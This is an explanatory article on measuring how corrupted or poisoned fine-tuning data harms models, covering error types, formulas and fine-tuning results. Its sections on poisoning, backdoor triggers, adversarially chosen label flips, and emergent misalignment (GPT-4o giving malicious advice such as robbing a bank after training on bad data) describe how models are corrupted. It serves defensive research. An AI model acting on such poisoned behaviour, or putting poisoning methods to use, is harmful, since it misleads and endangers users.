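# Testing model robustness with deliberately corrupted training data

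## What a corrupted-data test is and what it can answer

A corrupted-data test measures how much bad training data harms a machine-learning model. The tester deliberately makes some examples in a training set wrong, trains a model on that set, and compares it with a model trained the same way on correct examples. Because the tester planted the errors, they know how many there are and where, and can measure how much harm a given amount of error causes. Real datasets also contain errors, but nobody knows exactly how many or where.

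A language model first gains general ability through a long stage of training on very large amounts of text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular use. Each example pairs an input, such as "Can I take ibuprofen with a blood thinner?", with a *target*, the answer the developer wants. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the target more likely. This adjustment works the same way whether the target is right or wrong.

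*Label noise* means wrong targets, whatever their cause. *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán) lists insufficient information, expert mistakes and encoding errors among the causes. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) gives estimates for public image collections that range from about 8% wrong labels in a set of animal photographs to 38.5% in a set of a million clothing pictures, whose labels came from the text around each picture.

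*Poisoning* is corruption by someone who wants a particular bad behaviour from the model. A poisoner may use a *trigger*, a feature of the input such as an odd phrase, so that the bad behaviour appears only when the trigger does. The hidden link between the trigger and the behaviour is a *backdoor*. *Robustness* here means that the model's behaviour worsens little as the share of bad training examples rises. Many authors use the same word for a different property, resistance to hostile inputs.

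### The procedure on a small example

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to answer health questions but is unsure whether the answers in the training set are correct. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) built data suited to a corrupted-data test. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write 6,000 health questions, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. The obviously wrong answers are often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contain more technical detail and are harder to spot.

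The tester makes five copies of this set. One keeps all 6,000 correct answers, and the model trained on it is the *clean control*. In the other four, the tester replaces 300, 600, 1,500 and 3,000 of the correct answers with wrong ones, which gives *corruption rates* of 5, 10, 25 and 50%. The questions are the same in every copy. The tester then fine-tunes the same starting model on each copy, with the same settings, and tests all five models on the same questions, none of which appear in the training set. People with medical knowledge have verified the reference answers to these test questions. A plot of the drop in score against the corruption rate is called a *dose-response curve*.

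The test includes a clean control because fine-tuning changes a model even when every training answer is correct. A tester who compared the corrupted models with the untuned model would attribute that change to the planted errors too. The test questions are verified because if the answer key contained the same errors as the training data, models that had learned those errors would score higher.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, ran a test of this kind at Intel. Their model reads a message and picks one of several named options, for instance the department that should handle a support ticket. They corrupted labels only in the 2,818 training examples and left the 1,065 test items clean. The clean control got 86.9% right. Replacing 10% of the labels at random made no detectable difference, replacing 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and replacing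 40% lowered it by 8.7. Replacing 20% with the option that clean models most readily confused with the right one lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, more than twice the loss from random errors at the same rate. Each corrupted figure rests on a single training run. Four clean runs scored within about a tenth of a point of each other, so luck is an unlikely explanation for a gap that size, though Khan and Misri did not measure how much corrupted runs vary. A corruption rate is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of error was introduced.

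### Three questions

Testers can use corrupted data to find out how much accidental error the training process tolerates, whether a deliberate attacker could succeed, or whether anyone could detect or undo the damage. Each question needs a different test design, and a reassuring answer to one is not evidence about the others.

When the concern is accidental error, the planted mistakes stand in for those of tired annotators and careless data collection, and the test measures how accuracy changes as the share of mistakes grows. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports such results for three language models. One of them, Qwen2, sorted reviews into positive and negative with 94.4% accuracy after fine-tuning on clean data. With 20, 30 and 40% of the training labels flipped, accuracy fell to 90.7, 81.6 and 57.7%, the last not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.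 Typing errors in the same shares of the training reviews, with the labels left correct, changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The larger Llama-2 still scored 85.1% with 40% of the labels flipped.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) distinguishes poisoning from noise: a poisoner has a budget of examples to alter and chooses which ones, whereas noise alters examples at random. To learn whether an attack would work, the tester has to build it and count how often the unwanted behaviour appears. Ordinary accuracy can stay flat during an attack, since a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. An attack can also require far less corrupted data. According to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that as few as ten adversarial examples can compromise a model's safety training. In a set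 of 6,000, ten examples is a corruption rate of 0.17%, far below the lowest rate in the health example.

Known errors help most with testing detection and repair, because a tester with a list of the planted mistakes can count how many a data filter catches. The damage may also be visible inside the model. Wang and colleagues tracked an internal feature of GPT-4o that they associate with toxic characters. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training answers were bad, while their behavioural test still recorded no harm. They also took a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code and trained it on correct code. About 120 examples removed nearly all the malicious answers. They limit the claim to this kind of damage, and on a wider set of measures some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their starting level after 180 training steps.

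### Corrupted training data and corrupted inputs

Giving corrupted inputs to a finished model is a different test. The tester misspells a question, blurs a picture or slips in a hostile instruction, and observes how the model responds. The model's weights don't change, so the model behaves normally again on the next clean input. Corrupted training data change the weights, and the harm then reaches people who ask ordinary questions. Diochnos distinguishes the two as training-time and inference-time attacks. Inputs built to mislead a finished model are commonly called "adversarial examples".

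Testing a model on corrupted inputs cannot replace testing the effects of corrupted training data, or vice versa. A model may answer misspelled questions well but still have learned wrong doses from its training set. Hostile prompts can also make a model misbehave even if its training data was clean. Backdoor attacks need both kinds of corruption, because the attacker uses the training data to implant a behaviour in the weights and the input to trigger it.

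### Safety-relevant tasks and the trouble with averages

A task is safety-relevant when a wrong output can injure someone or help someone cause injury. Examples include giving medical advice, detecting hazards such as a person in the road or a fault in a machine, and refusing dangerous requests such as one for help with a weapon. In all of these tasks, the most important errors may occur on a small share of the model's inputs, and an average gives that share little weight.

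If a test has 1,000 images and ten of them show a hazard, a clean control that finds nine of the ten and raises no false alarms scores 99.9%. If corrupted training destroys the skill completely and the model answers "no hazard" every time, the model still scores 99.0%. That loss of 0.9 points can be too small to distinguish from the test's statistical uncertainty. For the run with 10% random errors, Khan and Misri could not exclude a loss of 1.7 points.

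An old definition from learning theory avoids this. Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* measures success separately on positive and negative cases and takes the lower score as the accuracy. By that measure, the clean control scores 90% and the ruined model scores zero. Refusal can likewise fail in two ways, since a model can comply with a dangerous request or turn down a harmless one. In a single average, improvement on harmless requests can offset a decline on dangerous ones.

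### Where the method comes from

The theory is older than the experiments on neural networks. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) explains the standard for learning from examples that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, which requires a learner to find, with high probability, a rule whose error stays under a small chosen bound. A year later Valiant let an adversary tamper with some of the examples, and suspected that learners could tolerate only very low rates of such errors. Kearns and Li proved this for a very wide range of problems, showing that the tolerable share of malicious errors is below the learner's target error rate. Random errors are much easier to tolerate. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) showed that a learner with enough data can cope with random label errors at any rate under one half,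 because the true rule still disagrees with the data less often than other rules do. This difference is the theoretical reason for separating the question about accidents from the question about attackers.

Software engineers, meanwhile, were routinely planting errors in programs. Mutation testing goes back to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) describes how an engineer makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small fault, such as a "less than" sign changed to "less than or equal to". The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them gives a different result on it than on the original program. The engineer grades the tests by the share of mutants they kill. A mutant can survive because the tests lack the case that would expose it or because the change doesn't affect what the program does.

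The same ambiguity applies to training data. When a model trained on 10% wrong answers scores the same as the clean control, the training may have been robust to the errors, or the verified questions may not cover the areas where the errors did harm.

The same chapter describes a way to estimate how many real faults remain. Suppose the developer of the health model plants 300 wrong answers, and a reviewer who does not know which they are finds 240 of them, or 80%, along with 40 errors that nobody planted. If the reviewer finds both kinds equally easily, the set held about 50 unplanted errors, and about ten remain. That is a large assumption, and the chapter warns against much confidence in such estimates. All conclusions from planted faults depend on how closely those faults resemble real ones. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews compared planted and real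 faults in programs and judged the results from mutants trustworthy on the data then available. That finding applies to program code, and separate evidence is needed for wrong health advice.

*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extended mutation testing to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from the training data as well as the program. Some of its mutations remove or add parts of the network. Others duplicate, delete or reorder training examples, add noise to them or give them false labels, and the engineer then retrains the model. The procedure for these data mutations resembles a corrupted-data test, but Ma and colleagues used it to grade the test set, and they state that they did not design their faults to imitate human ones. DeepCrime, a later tool, came closer to doing so, because its faults were derived from real ones, including labelling errors, according to *COMET*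 (2022). *DeepMetis* (2021) shows that mutation tests of this kind have an adjustable corruption rate, in the form of a setting for the share of labels to falsify.

Around the same time, machine-learning researchers were corrupting labels to find out why deep networks work. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in a standard set of small photographs with a random one. The networks still learned the training set perfectly, but they did no better than guessing on new pictures. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks again fitted every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and errors on new pictures rose steadily with the share corrupted. A perfect score on the training data is therefore no sign that the data are good, and a tester who looks only at how smoothly training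 went will learn almost nothing about the planted errors.

All of this work measured harm on the task that the training data covered. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious replies to questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Wang and colleagues then produced the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One of their models, fine-tuned on bad car advice, listed robbing a bank first when asked for ten quick ways to make money. Testing this model only on car repair would have revealed some wrong answers about cars but missed the broader harm.

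## Choosing the errors and predicting their effect

A tester who decides to make 20% of a training set wrong must also choose which examples to change and which wrong answers to give them. Those choices can matter more than the error rate. For some kinds of error, the tester can roughly predict the effect with a short calculation before running any training. A result far from the prediction suggests that the errors or the training differed from the plan.

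### Kinds of error a tester can plant

De Vries and Thierens (2023), in *Generating the Ground Truth*, sort label errors by whether the chance of an error is the same for every item, depends on the item's true class, or depends on the item itself. A tester can also corrupt the inputs and leave the targets unchanged, or write wrong answers in free text, where there is no fixed list of classes.

*Random flips* are the simplest errors. The tester picks examples at random, at the chosen rate, and replaces their labels. Li and Zhu explain that some researchers draw the replacement from all classes, including the right one, while others exclude the right one. With the first method, 20% noise makes only 18% of labels wrong in a ten-class set and 10% in a two-class set, so the tester should count how many labels differ from the originals. Random flips stand for slips unrelated to content, such as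 a misplaced click or a faulty export. Angluin and Laird give the example of a new customs official learning to recognise smugglers, whose training data are sometimes wrong because a search misses a stash or someone has hidden contraband in an innocent traveller's bag. Few real processes spread errors so evenly, but researchers use random flips as a baseline because they are easy to make and well understood.

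To create *class-dependent errors*, the tester sets a separate error rate for each true class and often chooses which wrong label replaces the true one. Li and Zhu give the examples of birds relabelled as planes and handwritten sevens as ones. These errors simulate the mistakes of annotators who overlook one category or confuse two similar ones. The tester checks the rates with the same count, done separately for each class. Diochnos notes that the rate for one class can exceed one half when an earlier model labels new data, since that model may be wrong about one part of the data most of the time.

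*Item-dependent errors* fall mostly on hard cases, such as a blurred photograph or a borderline diagnosis. One method in Li and Zhu's survey trains a network on clean data, records its predictions at several stages, and mislabels the items it found hardest with the class it wrongly favoured. That is cheap, but Li and Zhu object that it imitates the mistakes of networks and not those of people. The alternative is to pay people to label the data again and keep their mistakes, as other researchers did for a standard set of small photographs, CIFAR-10. That costs far more, and the tester then has to accept whatever errors people happen to make. To check such errors, the tester can ask fresh annotators which items they find difficult and see whether the planted errors cluster there. (How far artificial errors can stand in for real ones is a question for the later section on real use.)

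*Corrupted inputs* damage the question but keep the correct target. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* imitated typing errors by deleting, swapping, inserting or substituting one character in about 10% of words, and grammatical errors by exchanging "is" with "are" or "a" with "an" at a rate of about 15%. In real data, such errors come from hurried typing, poor scanning and unpractised writers. The tester has to check that the target is still correct after the change. If a typing error turns "15 mg" into "5 mg" in a question about a dose, the old answer may now be wrong, in which case the tester has added a label error without recording it.

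*Wrong free-text answers* can be made crudely by giving each question the answer to another. In the same study, a question about when the Eiffel Tower was built received the answer "the 10th century", and the French translation of "Swimming at night is dangerous" was replaced with a sentence about the strawberry season. Misaligned spreadsheet columns can cause similar errors in practice. A more careful method is to have a language model write wrong answers, as Wang and colleagues did with their obviously and subtly wrong health advice. Subtle errors represent common misconceptions and outdated guidance, and a later section compares their effects with those of obvious errors. Someone qualified should confirm that all the planted answers, or at least a sample, are wrong, because a model asked for a subtle mistake may produce a correct answer. A second reviewer who doesn't know which answers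 were planted can check how subtle they are. Those the reviewer spots at a glance should be counted as obvious.

### Errors already in the "clean" set

Most researchers take an existing dataset, assume its labels are correct and add errors to it. De Vries and Thierens object that nobody can then separate the effect of the added errors from that of the errors already present.

If a fraction *b* of the labels in a two-class dataset is already wrong and the tester randomly flips a fraction *p* of all labels, the wrong share becomes *b* + *p* − 2*bp*, because some flips correct labels that were already wrong. Li and Zhu's lowest estimate of the wrong share in a real image collection was 8%. Flipping 20% of the labels in a two-class set with that error rate makes 24.8% of them wrong, compared with 8% in the "clean" control.

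Errors in the test set make all differences look smaller. According to Diochnos, if a fraction ρ of the test labels is randomly flipped, a model with a true error rate of *R* appears to have an error rate of ρ + (1−2ρ)*R*. With 8% of test labels wrong, a perfect model scores 92% and a model that is wrong on 10% of items scores 83.6%, so a true loss of ten points appears as a loss of 8.4 points.

The same formula can also be used to estimate how noisy a set is. Even a perfect rule disagrees with the labels at the rate ρ, so Angluin and Laird could estimate the noise from the lowest disagreement that any rule achieved. This fails for a network that can memorise its training labels, so the developer has to measure the disagreement rate on examples the network has not seen. That rate includes the network's own mistakes, so it is an upper limit on the rate of random label errors.

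De Vries and Thierens avoid unknown label errors by training a model on a real dataset, treating its outputs as the correct labels, and planting errors in those. They can also hide some of the input columns and fill them in many times with plausible values, which turns each label into a probability and imitates cases that are truly uncertain. The method is designed for tabular data, and they recommend it for comparing training methods, not for tuning a model to a particular problem. A developer with 6,000 health answers can't use it and needs clinicians to check a sample. If they check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the whole set are wrong.

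### Describing the errors in formulas

A tester who plants label errors can record them in a *transition matrix*, a table whose entries are T_ij = P(observed *j* | true *i*), the probability that an item of true class *i* carries the label *j*. Suppose annotators who screen photographs for hazards miss 30% of the real hazards and wrongly flag 2% of the safe items. Their matrix is:

| True class | Labelled safe | Labelled hazard |
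|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Hazard | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Each row of the matrix adds up to one. For random flips between two classes at 20%, the rows would be 0.80 and 0.20, then 0.20 and 0.80. One matrix is not enough when the errors depend on the item. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) uses the general form, in which the probability of the observed label depends on the input as well as the true class. The tester can't fill in a separate matrix for every photograph, so they keep a list of the label changes instead.

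Free-text answers have no list of classes, so the mixture (1−ε)*P* + ε*Q* is more useful for them. *P* is the distribution of good examples, *Q* is the distribution of planted ones, and ε is the corruption rate. In the health example, *P* produces questions with correct answers, and *Q* produces similar questions with bad answers, such as subtly wrong ones. Two tests with the same ε can have completely different *Q*.

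The third formula predicts what a model will learn from noisy labels. Let η(x) be the true probability that an item *x* is a hazard. Let ρ1 be the rate at which annotators label hazards as safe and ρ0 the rate at which they label safe items as hazards. An item receives the label "hazard" in two ways. Either it is a hazard and the annotator catches it, with probability (1−ρ1)η(x), or it is safe and the annotator flags it anyway, with probability ρ0(1−η(x)). The sum is

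(1−ρ1−ρ0)η(x) + ρ0.

This is the *noisy posterior*. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the same relation. A model that learns its training labels faithfully learns the noisy posterior instead of η(x).

### Random flips mostly cost data

With random flips, both rates equal ρ. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows that the noisy posterior minus one half then equals (1−2ρ)(η(x) − 0.5). As long as ρ is below one half, the factor 1−2ρ is positive, so the more likely answer stays more likely. An item with a 90% chance of being a hazard has a 74% chance of being labeled one when annotators flip 20% of labels, and a 58% chance when they flip 40%. A model that flags everything above 0.5 should still flag it in both cases.

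Flipped labels do weaken the evidence, though. A rule that is wrong on 10% of items disagrees with 10% of clean labels, while the correct rule disagrees with none. When 40% of the labels are flipped at random, the two rules disagree with 42% and 40% of them. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to two, a factor of 1−2ρ, where ρ is the noise rate. Chance variation in an observed rate falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so a learner needs roughly 1/(1−2ρ)² times as many examples to detect the smaller gap as reliably. The multiplier is 1.6 at a noise rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. By this estimate, 10,000 labels with 40% flipped provide about as much evidence as 400 clean ones.

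Asking several annotators about each item doesn't avoid this. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) calculates how many votes a majority decision needs to be reliable, and that number grows by the same factor.

With more than two classes, the effect also depends on where the wrong labels go. If a tester flips 40% of the labels in a ten-class set and spreads the errors evenly, the right label keeps 60% of the examples and each wrong label gets about 4%. If all the errors go to one class, the split is 60 to 40. Khan and Misri's result with confusable labels fits this pattern.

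All of this assumes a learner that averages over many examples. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* describes one that instead learns a checklist, starting with every possible condition and removing any that a single positive example fails to meet. One mislabelled example can permanently remove a necessary condition, however many correct examples follow. The chapter's remedy is an algorithm that uses only proportions in large samples.

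### One-sided errors move the decision

The hazard annotators miss 30% of hazards and wrongly flag 2% of safe items, so the noisy posterior is 0.68η(x) + 0.02, where η(x) is the true probability of a hazard. The trained model flags an item only if this posterior exceeds 0.5, which requires η(x) to be above 0.48/0.68, or about 71%. An item with a 65% chance of being dangerous scores 0.46 and passes as safe, and even a certain hazard scores only 0.70. More data of the same kind won't help, because it only makes the model's estimate of the noisy posterior more precise.

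Moving the threshold helps. The formula is a rising straight line, so it leaves the order of the items unchanged, and *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) concludes that under class-dependent noise the only difficulty is finding the right threshold. Here the right threshold is 0.36 instead of 0.5. A tester who measures only the share of correct decisions at 0.5 cannot tell a shifted threshold, which is easy to correct if both error rates are known, from a lost ability to rank items by danger. The tester knows these rates for planted errors, but a developer seldom knows them for real ones. The size of the problem also depends on the threshold in use. If the developer already flags everything that scores above 0.10, the same annotators' errors move the effective threshold only to about 0.12.

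Little of this error pattern can be inferred from the overall corruption rate. If 1% of the items are hazards, these annotators mislabel three in ten hazards but only 2.3% of the whole set. Flipping 2.3% of the labels at random would mislabel just one hazard in 44.

One-sided errors can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that for any noise other than uniform random flips, the model that best fits the noisy labels may not be the best on clean ones. If the annotators who labeled the training data also labeled the validation set, a developer who uses that set to choose settings can end up with a model that makes the same one-sided errors they did.

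### Errors chosen to do the most harm

Learning theorists use ε for the error rate a developer will accept, which is not the ε in the mixture above. Kearns and Li proved that the exact limit for malicious errors is ε/(1+ε). The limit is 9.1% bad examples for a developer who wants at most 10% errors, and just under 1% for one who wants at most 1%.

Diochnos gives a short version of the proof. Suppose the data contain only two inputs, a common one and a rare one that makes up a share ε of the data. Two candidate rules agree on the common input and disagree on the rare one. Whenever the adversary can replace an example, it inserts the rare input with the wrong label. If the replacement rate is exactly ε/(1+ε), the rare input appears equally often with each label, whichever rule is true. No amount of data can then show the learner which rule is correct, and a wrong guess gives an error rate of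 ε.

A learner that guesses at random between the two labels on the rare input is wrong only half the time. Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that randomised answers halve the best achievable error in general. With 10% malicious examples, the best error is about 5.6%, compared with 11.1% for a fixed rule. Few people would want random answers from a hazard detector, though, and randomising still leaves a minimum error that the learner can't avoid. Random label flips don't impose such a minimum (*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, 2025).

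The adversary's power comes largely from choosing where the errors fall. Diochnos shows this with two results about adversaries that can change only labels. If chance decides which labels the adversary may change, a suitable learner can cope with any corruption rate below one half, much as it can with random flips. If the adversary picks the examples, corrupting slightly more than ε/2 of the data can be enough to raise the model's error rate to ε. The adversary finds a recognisable group that makes up a share ε of the data and flips just over half of its labels, so that most labels in the group are wrong. For example, it can make a model wrong on 10% of items by flipping slightly more than 5% of the labels.

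Accidents can also concentrate errors in one topic. If someone misreads one dosage table, most answers about one drug may be wrong while the corruption rate for the whole set stays under 1%. Testers concerned about this should plant clustered errors as well as scattered ones. The theorems describe worst cases, however, so they limit what anyone can guarantee but don't predict what a particular network will do.

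### Early learning, memorisation and consistent errors

The calculations for random flips assume a learner that stops once it finds the best general rule, but neural networks keep learning after that. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) describes two phases. A network first fits the correctly labelled examples, and during this phase it predicts the true class even for many of the mislabelled ones. Later it memorises the wrong labels too. Early on, the correct examples of a class all push the weights in similar directions, while random errors push in conflicting directions and largely cancel out. Once the network fits the correct examples, they have little effect on the weights, and the errors dominate the rest of training. The paper proves that even simple linear models go through the same two phases.

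*Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) tracked how a network memorised wrong labels on CIFAR-10 with 20% random label errors. By the fiftieth pass through the data, the network had memorised almost all of them. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), some cleaning methods use the delay before memorisation to drop suspect examples during training, a few at first and more as memorisation sets in. The damage therefore depends on how long training lasts, and a model may look robust after a short fine-tuning run only because the run ended before the model began memorising the errors.

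Consistent errors don't cancel out, because they all bias the model in the same direction. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small language models trained from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, every wrong solution contained its own random error. In the other, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed a single false rule. Krestnikov then measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution, compared with all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50%. A model with 86 million weights gave it 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed the false rule.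 When the models wrote their own solutions to test problems, they got 52.8% right after training on random errors and 35.5% right after training on consistent ones.

The models slightly preferred correct solutions to random errors, but models with 26 million weights or fewer showed no preference on this measure. They still wrote more correct solutions after random errors, probably partly because random errors divide their half of the data among many different answers, which leaves the correct answer as the most common one. Krestnikov warns that the usual measure compares the correct solution with only one wrong solution, which makes this division look like a preference for truth. The 86-million-weight model scored 87.4% on that measure. Users benefit from the extra correct solutions whatever causes them, but the benefit disappears when the errors agree with each other.

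In larger models, up to about 3 billion weights, the correct share fell to 43–45% when the wrong answers followed a learnable pattern, even though the correct solution still appeared more often in the data than the particular wrong one. The models kept a slight preference for the right answer under one such pattern, a false rule that altered only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception. All these models were trained from scratch, so the percentages may not carry over to fine-tuning. Still, a tester who plants wrong doses would do well to run two versions with the same error rate, one with a different random mistake each time and one with a consistent mistake, such as giving every child the adult dose.

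### Checking the predictions against a fine-tuning experiment

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, published in April 2026, allows a rough check. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million weights), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion) on three tasks. They used 10,000 training examples for sorting reviews, 10,000 for answering questions about a passage, and 20,000 for translating English into French. They corrupted 20, 30 or 40% of the examples and tested every model on clean data. The table gives accuracy for the reviews, F1 for the questions and BLEU for the translations. F1 and BLEU measure overlap with a reference answer, and higher is better for all three scores.

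| Task and model | Before tuning | Clean | Wrong labels 20 / 30 / 40% | Typing errors 20 / 30 / 40% | Grammar errors 20 / 30 / 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 0.1 | 91.3 | 90.7 / 88.8 / 75.5 | 91.7 / 91.3 / 90.9 | 91.4 / 91.3 / 91.4 |
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 70.0 | 94.4 | 90.7 / 81.6 / 57.7 | 94.2 / 94.0 / 94.2 | 94.2 / 94.5 / 94.3 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 1.1 | 94.1 | 91.6 / 95.1 / 85.1 | 94.0 / 94.4 / 94.1 | 94.4 / 94.2 / 93.8 |
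| Questions, GPT-2 | 8.1 | 35.5 | 33.7 / 32.6 / 31.6 | 35.3 / 34.9 / 44.0 | 35.8 / 35.7 / 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 41.0 | 68.0 | 60.9 / 51.9 / 49.7 | 70.0 / 69.6 / 69.6 | 70.7 / 70.5 / 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 20.0 | 85.7 | 79.0 / 52.2 / 73.9 | 86.9 / 86.1 / 83.7 | 85.2 / 86.0 / 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 3.8 / 2.5 / 1.8 | 5.0 / 4.9 / 4.8 | 5.1 / 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 18.3 | 44.8 | 43.5 / 42.4 / 42.7 | 45.3 / 45.4 / 44.5 | 44.0 / 44.9 / 44.2 |
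| Translation, Llama-2 | 16.6 | 52.0 | 51.9 / 50.0 / 50.4 | 53.1 / 51.7 / 52.0 | 52.1 / 51.9 / 52.7 |

Some of the predictions hold up. On the reviews, damage from wrong labels grows faster than the corruption rate, as the multipliers of 2.8, 6.3 and 25 suggest. The two larger models lost little in translation, where each wrong target was a different unrelated sentence, so the errors pointed in many directions and could cancel out. On the reviews, where each correct label had only one alternative, Qwen2 lost 37 points. The question task fits the predictions less well, because Qwen2 lost 18 points even though the wrong answers were also unrelated to the questions.

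Qwen2's result on the reviews also suggests that random flips do more than reduce the amount of useful data. It sorted 70.0% of the reviews correctly before any fine-tuning and 57.7% after fine-tuning with 40% wrong labels, whereas a lack of useful data would explain only a failure to improve. Memorisation may be part of the reason. GPT-2's translations lost the largest share of their clean score, and GPT-2 went through the data 30 times, compared with three times for Qwen2 and ten for Llama-2. But GPT-2 is also the smallest of the three models and could hardly translate even after clean training, so the number of passes may have had little to do with its larger loss.

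The wrong labels may not have been random either. In a side experiment on GPT-2, the researchers compared flipping labels at random with flipping them on examples selected by "influence", an estimate of how strongly each example affects the trained model. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 82.3% for random flips and 75.5% for selected ones, and the main table reports 75.5%. If the researchers selected the examples for the other rows in the same way, the wrong-label columns overstate the harm careless annotators would do and are closer to the effect of an attack.

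The typing and grammar columns are flat, and the paper concludes that such errors do little harm and sometimes help. This is partly because the errors change so little of the data. A wrong label replaces the whole target, while typing errors change one character in about a tenth of the words in an affected text and leave the target unchanged. With 40% of the texts affected, only about 4% of all words contain a typing error. The table therefore compares severe damage to the targets with slight damage to the inputs, and heavier damage to the inputs could have a quite different effect.

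Scores sometimes rose with more corruption. Llama-2 classified reviews better with 30% wrong labels (95.1%) than with 20% (91.6%) or none (94.1%). On questions, its score fell to 52.2 at 30% and recovered to 73.9 at 40%. GPT-2 scored eight points above its clean score on questions when 40% of the passages contained typing errors, but slightly below it at 20% and 30%. There is no obvious reason why extra errors would improve a model like this. Differences between training runs are a more likely cause, since most results appear to come from a single run.

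To check this for one cell, the researchers trained Llama-2 three more times on reviews with 40% wrong labels, changing only the *random seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. The three models scored 95.7, 83.5 and 27.2%. With clean labels, the same seeds gave 94.5, 94.5 and 94.0%. One corrupted run showed no damage, and another scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. The corruption made the results less predictable as well as worse on average, so the 85.1% in the table could have been very different with another seed.

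That weakens several of the paper's finer conclusions, such as that larger models withstand wrong labels better on reviews and translation but worse on questions. It also weakens the evidence for the apparent benefits of corruption. Qwen2 scored about two points above its clean result on questions in all six typing and grammar cells, but all six are compared with the same clean run. If that run scored low by chance, all six gains are inflated.

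Comparing the models' internal representations gave steadier results. The researchers used a similarity score that equals one when two models represent a set of texts in the same way. Clean models trained with different seeds scored at least 0.89 against each other, while models trained on corrupted data scored between 0.11 and 0.42 against a clean one. The internal representation had shifted even on test items where the corrupted model gave the same answer as the clean one.

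## Setting how much data to corrupt

The tester needs to try several corruption rates, because a single rate gives only one point on the dose-response curve. The health example started at 5%, and adding a 1% rate, or 60 wrong answers among 6,000, extends the range to lower rates.

Low corruption rates come closest to what a careless supplier or an attacker might introduce into a dataset. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that most backdoor research uses rates of 5% or less, because an outside attacker controls little of the data and has to avoid notice. The same paper uses higher rates as stress tests. Some damage also appears only at high rates. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only once somewhere between 25% and 75% of the answers were wrong, so a series that ends at 10% would miss it.

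It helps to nest the doses, so that the 60 wrong answers in the 1% set also appear in the 5% set, and so on. If the tester draws new errors for each dose, two sets differ in which questions have wrong answers as well as in how many. But with nesting, one unrepresentative draw affects the whole series, so it is worth repeating at least one dose with a fresh draw.

### Replacing correct answers or adding wrong ones

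A tester can reach a given corruption rate by replacing correct answers with wrong ones, or by keeping all the correct answers and adding wrong ones. Adding requires more wrong answers, because a tester who starts with *N* correct examples and keeps them all has to add *N* × *r*/(1−*r*) wrong ones to reach a rate of *r*.

| Rate | Replacing: wrong + correct | Adding: wrong + correct | Total after adding |
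|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 + 5,940 | 61 + 6,000 | 6,061 |
| 5% | 300 + 5,700 | 316 + 6,000 | 6,316 |
| 10% | 600 + 5,400 | 667 + 6,000 | 6,667 |
| 25% | 1,500 + 4,500 | 2,000 + 6,000 | 8,000 |
| 50% | 3,000 + 3,000 | 6,000 + 6,000 | 12,000 |

Replacing correct answers with wrong ones keeps the length of training constant, but it also removes a correct answer for every wrong one added. If the model gets worse at the 50% dose, the cause could be the 3,000 wrong answers or the loss of 3,000 correct ones. The tester can check by training another model on only the remaining 3,000 correct answers. If that model does about as well as the clean control, the loss of correct answers doesn't explain the decline.

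In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) replaced correct examples with incorrect ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, of which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% were correct, with three seeds for each set. Their series has no clean control, because the point they plot at 100% correct is GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The abstract describes the loss of performance from 10–25% wrong answers as dramatic, but the results section calls it insignificant. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 correct answers would have helped to show which description is right.

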